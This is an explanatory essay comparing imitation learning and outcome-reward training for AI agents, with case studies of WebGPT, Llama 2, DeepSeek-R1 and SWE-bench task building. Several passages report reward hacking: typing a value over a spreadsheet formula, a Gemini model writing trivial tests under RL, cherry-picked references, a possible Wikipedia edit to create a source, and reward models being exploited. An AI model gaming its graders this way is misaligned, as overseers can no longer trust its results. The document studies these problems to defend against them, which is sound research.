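# The cost of expert demonstrations and of reward design in training AI agents

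## Demonstrations, rewards and the question of cost

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps. At each step, it reads the state of a computer and takes an action. Most agents today run on a language model, a neural network pretrained to predict text. Developers have two main ways to train such a model further for a particular kind of work. They can record skilled people doing the work and train the model to copy them step by step. Or they can let the model attempt the work itself, grade the results with a program or a written list of criteria, and reinforce what the model did in the attempts that scored well.

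The leading laboratories now rely heavily on grading. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, trace the shift to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since widened the range of tasks and used more computing power to train on them. They may prefer grading because recordings of experts at work cost too much to buy in the quantities that training needs, or because copying experts cannot produce the skill that developers want.

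### One task, two kinds of training data

Suppose someone has to fix a formula in a workbook. Cell B11 should total the sales in rows 2 to 10, but its formula, =SUM(B2:B9), leaves out row 10.

To train a model by imitation, a developer hires an accountant and records her screen, clicks and keystrokes. She selects cell B11, reads the formula, scrolls up to see where the data end, changes B9 to B10 and checks the new total. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including what she observed and did at each step. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded for a model to copy, usually from a skilled person. Each training example pairs everything up to a given moment with the accountant's next action. Per-step imitation rewards the model only for matching the demonstrator's next action, not for anything later. For language models, the usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues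 the text prediction of pretraining on the new records.

The reward route needs an environment, the software world in which the agent acts, rather than a recording of the accountant. An engineer builds the environment. Barber and Denain give a copy of Excel as an example. Someone then writes a task within it: an instruction, a starting workbook and a way to grade the result. A program that grades the result is called a verifier. Here it could compare B11 with the correct total, but an agent could pass that check by typing the right number over the formula. A better verifier would also change the figure in B10 and check whether the total changes. When a program can't judge something, such as whether the note to the sales manager is clear, a person or a model grades it using a rubric, a written list of criteria.

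The model then makes many attempts at the task, each called a rollout, and the training algorithm makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. This is outcome-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning (RL). People in the industry use these terms more loosely. Some use "environment" for a single task in its own software container, and others for a whole collection of tasks.

### The two objectives

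Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, write the per-step imitation loss for agents that work through a command line. In slightly simplified notation it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ; θ)

The outer sum runs over the N demonstrations and the inner sum over the steps of each. The expert's action at step t is aₜ, the history hₜ is everything observed and done before it, θ is the model's weights, and p is the probability the model assigns to the expert's action. If the model gives the accountant's edit a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss; if the probability is 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss. A language model writes each action as a string of tokens, or word fragments, so the log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.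 SFT can therefore implement the formula one token at a time.

Their experiments used another model as the demonstrator, training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on trajectories from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation, and it uses the same loss as training on a human expert's demonstrations.

Outcome-reward training maximises a different quantity:

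J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

τ is a trajectory that the model produces, R(τ) is the grade of the whole attempt (1 if the verifier passes it and 0 if not, or something in between with a rubric), and E is the average over the attempts the model might make. The formula doesn't include an expert's actions. A common kind of algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them, so a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails provides no training signal. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solved 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. SFT doesn't require the model to solve the task already, since a single good trajectory is enough to train on. One interviewee explained the growth of SFT for tool use by saying that it is the more practical method where good trajectories are easy to produce and a reliable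 grader is hard to get.

### Why imitation counts as myopic

A training objective is myopic if it gives a step no credit for its later consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, put the contrast in terms of what an agent maximises when it chooses action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Under ordinary RL it is

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j

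where r is the reward for a step and γ a discount on later rewards. Myopic optimisation keeps the first term and drops the rest, which is the same as setting γ to zero.

Per-step imitation scores each action separately. When the accountant scrolls up to see where the data end, the model gets credit for scrolling at that point because she did. Under outcome reward, scrolling earns nothing by itself and becomes more likely only because attempts that include it pass more often. The histories in the imitation loss also come from the recording, so the model's action at one step can't change its score at the next, and it has no incentive to make later steps easier for itself. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post from the alignment research community, gives the example of a myopic imitator, which would never hand a person an oversimplified plan just to make the person's execution of it easier to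 copy.

The resulting agent can still act with foresight. The accountant scrolled so that she could look before editing, and a model that copies her reliably will do the same. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about language models, which learn by predicting one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and treats the first as insufficient for the second. Below, "myopic" always describes the objective. An imitator's foresight comes from the demonstrator and from whatever the model learned in pretraining.

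The recorded histories also have a drawback, because they don't cover the situations the model gets into after its own mistakes. *RLIF* (2023) gives the standard result that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

### Why some safety researchers want myopic objectives

An agent that maximises a grade may find ways to get it without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and typing a number over the formula in B11 is a mild case.

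Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, is an early argument for supervising AI systems by process rather than by outcome. In process supervision, a human judges whether each step is sensible. For an AI that advises on business decisions, outcome supervision means training on later returns, while process supervision means training it to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that outcome measures invite gaming, and more so as systems get smarter. They also argue that for long tasks such as multi-decade forecasting or policy, outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather, which runs against the usual assumption that rewards are the cheap option.

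Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, a method that trains on a myopic objective and needs no demonstrations. An overseer scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see the outcome, and the training algorithm passes no credit back from later steps. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were trivial to satisfy, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on held-out tests. When the researchers kept the same rewards but passed no credit from the coding step back to the test-writing step, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The comparison is clean because only the flow of credit differed. However,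 the researchers designed this two-step setting to show the problem, and they had to prompt the model to program badly so that RL had something to improve.

MONA's developers acknowledge that a myopic agent can still cheat within a single step and will miss good strategies that its overseer would not recognise in advance. Their example of such a strategy is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top Go players at first took for a blunder. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* is more pessimistic about the loss of capability. It argues that the loss might be nil for present systems but "super high" for AI powerful enough to transform society, because such an AI has to learn from the results of its own actions.

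So the safety case covers a family of objectives, and per-step imitation is the simplest and has been used in practice the longest. Whether developers could return to it depends on how much it costs and what agents trained this way can do.

### What each route costs

Each demonstration takes an expert's time, h hours at an hourly wage w, and somebody then has to check it, at a cost of q. For N demonstrations the bill is

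N(hw + q)

and the thousandth costs about as much as the first.

The reward route spreads its costs differently:

E + M(v + KGc)

| Symbol | Cost item | When the developer pays it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | Building the environment | Once, until it is obsolete |
| v | Writing one task with its verifier or rubric | For each of M tasks |
| c | Computing power for one rollout (tokens × price per token) | For every rollout |
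| G | Number of rollouts per task in one training run | Multiplies c |
| K | Number of runs that reuse the task | Multiplies c |

Whether a cost is fixed or marginal depends on what the developer wants more of. E is fixed however many tasks the environment holds. According to Barber and Denain, a spreadsheet clone might support hundreds of tasks, which makes its cost per task small. Coding environments often hold just one, which developers accept because a code repository is cheap to set up. The cost v is marginal when the developer adds a task but fixed when they add a rollout. Once a task exists, each further attempt costs only c and needs no expert. This is the main reason to expect rewards to scale better than demonstrations, since every additional demonstration requires paying someone.

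The cost of the grader, v, and the cost of computing, KGc, are both easy to underestimate. Graders rarely work on the first pass, and a founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make one robust against reward hacking. This also takes skilled labour, so experts using the reward route spend their hours specifying and testing the task instead of doing it. On computing, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected a rollout on a demanding task to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. Assuming 64 rollouts per run and five runs, they estimated $2,400 of computing per task. Their company sells RL tasks, and they use the estimate to argue that laboratories should pay more for them, but the method of calculation is sound. The forum commenter jsd notes that environments can be reused in several training runs but may eventually become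 obsolete, and a model learns little from a task it nearly always solves.

The formulas leave out the computing power that SFT uses, which increases with the length of the demonstrations. When Dang and colleagues lengthened the training trajectories from about 4,000 tokens to about 16,000, training time rose from 10 hours to 51. The number of benchmark tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 24 to 29 at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 26 at 16,000. For human demonstrations, this computing cost will usually be small compared with the wage, because the model trains on each trajectory and does not have to generate dozens of new ones. The formulas also leave out the engineering of a large RL system. A developer pays for that once, but it is still a barrier. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories were more interested in SFT because large RL pipelines are hard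 to get working.

A demonstration and a task differ in value, so N and M do not trade off one for one. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the information in the two kinds of training signal. Predicting the next token of existing text yields up to 16 bits per token early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits towards the end. A pass or fail yields at most one bit for the whole attempt, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 5% success rate, it yields about 0.3 bits. Even a full bit, spread over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, is only 0.0001 bits per token.

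Per-step imitation trains on every token of the expert's actions, so it shares much of the advantage of text prediction. But these figures are upper bounds, and much of the information in a text is of little use to anyone, whereas whether an attempt worked nearly always matters. Partial credit can also let a reward carry more information. The calculation still explains why training must incur the cost c so many times.

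### Two explanations and their predictions

According to the cost explanation, developers relied less on imitation because demonstrations were more expensive to scale than rewards. According to the capability explanation, it was because imitation could not reach the skill they wanted at any price. A weakness of imitation is therefore a matter of cost if more demonstrations would fix it, even if the number required is absurd, and a matter of capability only if it would remain with unlimited demonstrations.

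There is a theoretical reason to take the second explanation seriously. Farquhar and colleagues describe perfect imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert, because the agent does only as well as the person it copies. If an overseer scores each action by the reward the expert could expect to collect from there on, myopic optimisation guarantees a policy at least as good as the expert's, which they describe as a 1-step improvement. Ordinary RL optimises over the whole attempt and isn't tied to the expert. This ordering assumes perfect optimisation and counts only measured reward, including any the agent gains by hacking. It also matters only where developers want an agent to outperform their best demonstrators, which they presumably don't for the formula in B11.

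The explanations part ways under three conditions.

| Condition | Cost explanation | Capability explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations become cheap | Developers go back to imitation for most of training and lose little by it | Developers use the cheap demonstrations to get a model started, and keep outcome rewards for the rest |
| Verifiers are dear | Developers go on buying demonstrations in that field | Developers pay for verifiers anyway, or accept a weaker agent |
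| Both routes get the same budget | The better agent comes from whichever route is cheaper in that field | Outcome reward wins once the model nears its demonstrators' level, even where demonstrations are the cheaper |

The equal-budget comparison is the easiest to misread. If the reward route wins, the budget may simply have bought too few demonstrations, as the cost explanation would predict. Testing whether cost is the limit requires adding more demonstrations and checking whether the agent keeps improving. Cheap demonstrations are also a tricky test when they come from distilling a stronger model. If that model got its skill from outcome rewards, someone has already paid E, v and c, so the student's low cost is little evidence of what imitation could have done without those rewards.

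Developers are also likely to mix the two methods, partly because a model can't learn from outcome rewards until it sometimes succeeds, and demonstrations are one way to get it to that point. An explanation has to account for how much of the training developers moved from one method to the other.

Ought offers another possible reason for the shift, which fits neither explanation well. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for RL on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. That infrastructure can be counted as a fixed cost the labs had already paid. But they also described a "research aesthetic" that favoured outcome-based methods even where those worked worse. If they were right, some of the shift was due to taste.

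Whether cost or capability was the obstacle to myopic training matters for the safety argument. If it was cost, cheaper demonstrations could bring myopic training back without a loss of performance, and a developer with no interest in safety might adopt it to save money. If it was capability, the trade-off that Farquhar and colleagues found would remain even with cheaper data, and somebody would have to accept a weaker agent to get one whose plans people can follow. Even if cheaper demonstrations are enough, it matters who gave them. Imitating a person keeps an agent close to strategies that people understand. A student that imitates an RL-trained model has an equally myopic objective, but it copies actions that earned its teacher reward, and those may include reward hacks that nobody noticed.

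## Written, judged and checked answers: WebGPT, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI in 2021, Meta in 2023 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 each tried both kinds of training on the same family of models and published their reasons for relying more on one of them. The OpenAI and Meta models were far weaker than today's, but the two cases remain useful because both developers counted the pieces of human work that went into each kind of training.

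### A browser that people and models could share

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations, so a good answer runs to about a paragraph. Because GPT-3 handled only text, the researchers built it a text-based browser. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, its past actions and the part of the page at the cursor. This summary was its only memory of earlier steps. It replied with one command from a short list, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, finding a phrase or quoting a passage. When it gave the command to stop or reached its limit on actions, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

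Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser, with almost the same information and commands as the model. The researchers could then record the sessions and train the model to predict each next command, a form of per-step imitation they call behaviour cloning. Some of this training was necessary because the pretrained model had not learned the format of valid commands.

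To provide data for a reward model, contractors read two model-written answers to the same question and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train the reward model, a version of the language model that outputs a score instead of text, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a person would prefer. They then used the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the score at the end of a session was the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the clone. In best-of-n selection, the model answered the question n times and the system kept the answer with the highest score. Selection needs no further training, but answering each question takes n times as much computing.

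WebGPT's contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each and made 21,548 comparisons at about 10 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of comparing. Comparisons were slow because the contractors had detailed instructions for them. They could rate how trustworthy each reference was and mark whether a source supported each claim, although most of these steps were optional in nine out of ten comparisons. Even with these instructions, two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed only 73% of the time.

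Each WebGPT comparison took ten minutes, but training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equal, which carries at most 1.6 bits of information. A demonstration took 15 minutes and supplied every command in a session plus a written answer. Judged only by information per minute of work, comparisons were less efficient than demonstrations.

### What the comparisons bought

The comparisons were worth the money. With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred the best of 64 answers to the plain clone's answer 68% of the time, to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning (RL) did less well, with people preferring its answers to the clone's 58% of the time, and combining it with best-of-n selection added little. Nakano and colleagues also found that tuning the clone carefully closed much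 of the gap they had first seen between it and the RL model, so part of RL's early advantage came from a weak baseline.

WebGPT gives answer quality as the reason for collecting comparisons. It says that training on demonstrations alone doesn't directly optimise quality and is "unlikely to lead far beyond human performance". The expense it mentions is that of human evaluation, which it replaced with a reward model in some experiments.

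But the clone had probably not reached human performance. The reward scores work like Elo ratings in chess, with a lead of one point corresponding to a 73% preference. The best-of-64 system led the clone by about 0.75 points and the contractors by about 0.24. The clone was therefore about half a point behind the people it copied, and would have won only about 37% of comparisons with them. The same calculation puts the RL model at about 45%. These are rough estimates, since they combine results from separate comparisons, but they suggest that the clone was well below the ceiling that the researchers worried about.

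Each doubling of the number of demonstrations also raised the clone's score by about 0.13 points. At that rate, closing the half-point gap would have taken about four doublings, or roughly 100,000 demonstrations and 25,000 hours of work, and more if the trend had flattened. The comparisons took 3,600 hours on top of the original demonstrations, and with best-of-64 selection they were enough for the model to overtake the contractors.

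So up to the contractors' level, WebGPT looks like a case for the cost explanation, whatever reason its developers gave. Only the gain from 50% to 56% might have been out of reach for imitation, and Nakano and colleagues allow that a clone could beat its demonstrators by being less noisy than they are. The saving on labour also required extra computing that imitation would have avoided, because the system had to generate 64 answers every time someone used it.

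The grader also introduced risks that the demonstrations didn't have. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that would convince a contractor. They also considered a browser that could fill in forms, which a model might use to edit Wikipedia and create a source for its own answer. If a model happened to do this, RL would probably reinforce it, even though no demonstrator had done so.

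### Meta stops buying written answers

Meta described a similar choice for its chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). These models answered in conversation and did not operate a browser, so a demonstration was a prompt with a written reply. Meta had access to millions of such examples from third parties, but many lacked variety and quality. It got better results by setting them aside and using several thousand that annotators wrote to its specification. An annotator would write, for instance, a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements and then the poem itself.

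Meta stopped collecting handwritten answers after 27,540 examples. Its researchers had compared the annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's on 180 examples, and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. They concluded that they could move annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. From then on, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, about 51 for each handwritten example.

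This reason is mainly about quality, since copying people teaches a model little once it writes about as well as they do. But deciding how annotators should spend their time is also a decision about cost, even when nobody mentions a price. Meta wasn't trying to reduce its total spending. The comparisons used more labour than the written answers, unless writing an example took more than 51 times as long as making a comparison. Meta paid for them because they were still improving its reward models, whose accuracy had not levelled off by the end of collection.

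The comparisons were also a recurring expense. As the chat model improved, its answers became less like those the reward model had been trained on, and a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on unfamiliar answers. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons, using its latest model, before each new round of training. Learned graders need this kind of upkeep, so they are not a one-off expense like the program that checks cell B11 against the correct total.

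It is hard to tell how far Meta's finding extends. The check covered only 180 examples, and Meta noticed that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the resulting model, so better writers might have remained useful for longer. The task matters too, since an annotator has no great advantage over a language model in writing a poem about the periodic table, but an accountant who knows a company's books might have one.

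According to *Llama 2*, many of the team at Meta initially preferred supervised annotation because it gave a denser signal, and considered reinforcement learning unstable. Ought had suggested a year earlier that laboratories favoured outcome-based methods partly for aesthetic reasons, but such a preference doesn't explain Meta's decision.

### Reasoning that a rule can check

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, OpenAI said reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break down difficult steps and try another approach when the current one fails.

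DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for a model of this kind in January 2025. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had been through pretraining but no fine-tuning, and applied reinforcement learning to it directly. They called the result R1-Zero. Training repeated these steps:

1. The training program puts a question into a template that asks for the reasoning first and then the answer, each inside its own tags.
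2. The model writes 16 responses to it.
3. A set of rules grades each response. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one and awards 1 or 0. In programming, it runs the code against test cases. There is a further reward for using the tags properly, but nothing grades the reasoning itself.
4. The algorithm works out how each response did relative to the other 15.
5. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

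The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If rᵢ is the reward for response i, the response's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose all 16 responses use the tags properly and four have the right answer. Each right response then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success gets a strong push. The update then maximises the average over the group of

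min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − βD

ρᵢ is the response's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds that ratio within ε of 1, so a single update can't change the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, which the researchers refreshed every 400 steps, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

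Every part of a response gets the same advantage, so the objective is the opposite of myopic. Even a false start gets full credit if the model recovers and reaches the right answer.

Each training step used 32 questions and 512 responses, and Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 steps, for about 5.3 million responses. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several responses to each problem and took the most common answer. The average human contestant scores well below both figures.

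The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. After 8,200 steps, the researchers raised the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero still learned by imitating human reasoning, though DeepSeek didn't have to pay anyone to write it. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

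### What the training cost

DeepSeek published its computing costs later in the year, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It assumed that renting an H800 chip cost $2 an hour.

| Item | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
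| Training R1, the version for release | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out salaries, annotators and the earlier experiments on a smaller model, which ran on other chips. It also leaves out pretraining the base model, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts at about $5.3 million and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million. The reinforcement learning was cheap partly because it started from this base model, which cost about 20 times as much as the whole R1 project.

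The computing cost $202,000 for 5.3 million responses, or about four cents each. That would pay a person earning $10 an hour for about 14 seconds. The training set had about 80,000 reasoning questions, so the computing cost about $2.50 per question. Erdil and colleagues estimated $2,400 for a demanding agent task, nearly a thousand times more, because an agent's attempts are much longer and they assumed more attempts per task.

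The graders also took little work to build, because DeepSeek picked questions that other people had already answered. Its 26,000 mathematics questions came from exams and contests, and its 22,000 science questions were multiple choice. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Some programming problems, including 7,655 from two contest sites, had no public tests. For these, an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test cases, and the researchers filtered the results using submissions they knew to be right or wrong.

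Contest questions are therefore close to the best case for training with rewards. The environment is little more than a text box, each task needs almost no new expert labour, and an attempt costs a few cents. A developer looking only at price would have chosen outcome rewards here even if imitation had worked just as well.

### DeepSeek's case against human-written reasoning

Guo and colleagues say that depending on human-annotated reasoning "hinders scalability", and they describe assembling a good set of examples for SFT as labour-intensive, but they give no price for human-written reasoning. Their stated reason for skipping SFT before R1-Zero was a suspicion that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, not cost.

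DeepSeek-R1 argues that human demonstrations of reasoning introduce cognitive biases. A model trained to replicate them, it says, is "inherently capped" by its examples and can't find better ways of reasoning that no human would use. The paper also says that the solutions people write often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

The complaint about omitted steps is about cost. Mathematicians usually write up the route that worked, but a developer could pay them to record their false starts and checks as well. That would be slow and expensive, but it would answer the objection. Only the claim about a cap belongs to the capability explanation.

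A comparison with DeepSeek-V3 could support the claim that human demonstrations cap performance. V3 started from the same base model as R1-Zero, went through conventional SFT and reinforcement learning, and scored 39.2% on AIME, half of R1-Zero's score. But V3's fine-tuning was meant to produce a good general assistant, so the gap reflects differences in subject matter and effort as well as method. A fair test would fine-tune the base model on long human-written solutions, with the checks and dead ends left in, and keep adding more until the scores stopped rising.

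### Why people edited the reasoning after all

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. The model was also weak outside the subjects it had trained on. For the version it meant to release, DeepSeek began with SFT on a few thousand examples of reasoning, which it called cold-start data. According to the *Nature* supplement, the motive was "primarily product-driven", since users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like first-person human thought. The researchers also warned that this style might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

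R1-Zero drafted these examples by producing several solutions to each problem, and a filter kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model used their versions as a guide for rewriting many more, and people checked the results. The annotators contributed style to solutions whose mathematics came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek brought people back to improve the quality of the product, and kept the cost down by having them edit solutions instead of writing them from scratch.

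The developers then alternated between the two methods. They applied reinforcement learning to the cold-start model, had it generate a much larger set of solutions, and kept only the correct ones. They added other material, fine-tuned the base model again on all of it, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The scores at each stage are below, in per cent. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

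| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT of the base model on the cold-start data | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | RL on Dev1 | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | RL on Dev3 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

Dev1 scored lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the cold-start set. Still, imitation alone, on a few thousand examples, raised the score from the base model's roughly 16% to 59%. Dev3 also learned by imitation, and it matched R1-Zero on AIME. It scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, 77.3% to 88.1%, but clearly higher on programming contests.

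Training that only rewards copying the next token was therefore enough to reach R1-Zero's level on AIME, given the right examples. Those examples came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, so Dev3's result is weak evidence of what people could have taught it. Still, the result implies that if human-written reasoning falls short, the problem is what people can write, or can be paid to write, rather than training by copying.

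The complaint about scalability is plausible given the number of examples. About 600,000 of Dev3's examples were reasoning solutions, and those in mathematics averaged about 6,000 tokens. If each solution took a person an hour to write, 300 people would have to work full-time for a year to write them all. DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $10,000 for creating all of its SFT data.

### Reasons the papers may leave out

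DeepSeek's argument doesn't mention wages, but this is only weak evidence that wages didn't matter. Researchers choose which reasons to publish. They would report that a model found better reasoning than people can write, because that is a scientific result, but they may leave out that they saved money on annotators. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose what they pay for data.

Existing expertise, which Ought had also pointed to, could also have played a part. WebGPT's reward model and reinforcement learning followed an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, and John Schulman, one of WebGPT's leaders, had developed the RL algorithm it used. At DeepSeek, Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, was a core contributor to R1. Teams like these could try outcome rewards with little extra work, whatever the price of a demonstration.

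The developers' actions are better evidence than their statements. OpenAI and Meta both paid for more human judgement after they had demonstrations, so neither was simply trying to spend less on people. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without new human solutions, but it used questions whose answers were already available for free.

### Where DeepSeek went on imitating

Outside mathematics, science, logic and code, DeepSeek relied much more on examples. About 200,000 of Dev3's training examples covered non-reasoning tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek reused many of them from V3's fine-tuning set. Guo and colleagues explain that where they had no reliable reward, they used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

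In one DeepSeek run with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept climbing while the model's performance on programming contests fell. So in the final round of training R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It avoided learned reward models for the reasoning questions, partly because models learn to exploit them and partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing.

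This is close to what the cost explanation predicts, which is that demonstrations remain in use where graders are expensive. But DeepSeek said it couldn't build a dependable grader for writing, and it didn't say how much a better one would cost. The obstacle was cost if more money could have produced such a grader. Otherwise, DeepSeek kept using demonstrations because the alternative was technically out of reach, and neither explanation accounts for that kind of limit on reward design.

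A software project's own tests can check a repair, and DeepSeek included some bug-fixing problems with unit tests in its training data. But evaluating each attempt took so long that it slowed down the reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek did little of it on software engineering tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public code repositories, R1 resolved 49.2% and V3 resolved 42.0%, a small gain compared with the doubling of the AIME score.

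## Software repair tasks built from code repositories

DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests were slow to run, but it didn't have to write those tests. When programmers fix a bug in a public project, they usually leave a description of the problem, the corrected code and often a test that would catch the bug if it came back. A developer of AI agents can turn these into a task with a verifier without paying for the programmers' time.

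### From an old bug fix to a graded task

Many public projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores each project in a repository with its full history of saved changes, called commits. Users report problems as issues, and a programmer who wants to fix one submits a pull request, a set of changes for the project's maintainers to accept or refuse. The changed lines are called a patch.

One task in SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug reports on which DeepSeek tested R1, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even when it had no username to look up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the fix, which adds two lines just before the query:

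    if username is None or password is None:
        return

To make a task out of a fix like this, a builder takes the following steps:

1. Choose the commit. The builder looks for an accepted pull request that resolves an issue and changes both the code and its tests, and takes the project as it stood just before. The changes to the code become the reference solution, and the changes to the tests become the verifier.
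2. Rebuild the software at that point. Django has to run again with the versions of Python and of other packages that worked at the time. The builder installs everything in a container, a sealed software environment that can run on other machines, and records the exact versions.
3. Find the tests that fail. The builder runs the new tests on the old code, and at least one must fail. For the Django bug, a suitable test would try to log in without a username and count the database queries. The old code makes one, so the test fails.
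4. Apply the programmers' fix and run the tests again. Every test that failed must now pass, and every test that passed must still pass. The second condition catches a fix that breaks something else, such as a login function that never queries the database at all.
5. Discard unstable cases. Some tests fail because of the operating system or the Python version, or give different results from one run to the next. Repeated runs expose many of these, and a builder who kept them would be grading the agent partly at random.

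The agent then gets the issue and the old code, without the tests or the fix. It succeeds if the resulting code passes all the tests, even if its fix differs from the original two lines. The builder should also remove the project's later history because, as one researcher warned Barber and Denain, a model can find the answer in future commits.

In the cost formula for the reward route, v is the price of writing a task and its verifier. Most of v disappears for software repair tasks because the repository already contains the issue, the fix and the tests. The remaining cost is E, the work of getting the software to run. Barber and Denain count this as cheap, but *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) states that building an environment for each repository quickly becomes the dominant systems cost. Both can be true, because even a low environment cost can be the largest one when the issue,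 the fix and the tests cost nothing.

### From 2,438 tasks to 800,000

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found 64,689 candidate tasks in 358 Python projects but tried to build working installations for only 11 of the projects. Old software depends on old versions of other software, and Python has no universal way of installing them. The researchers did much of the configuration by hand. The work took about 200 hours of their time and 10,000 core-hours of computing, and it produced 2,438 tasks, or about five minutes of labour per task.

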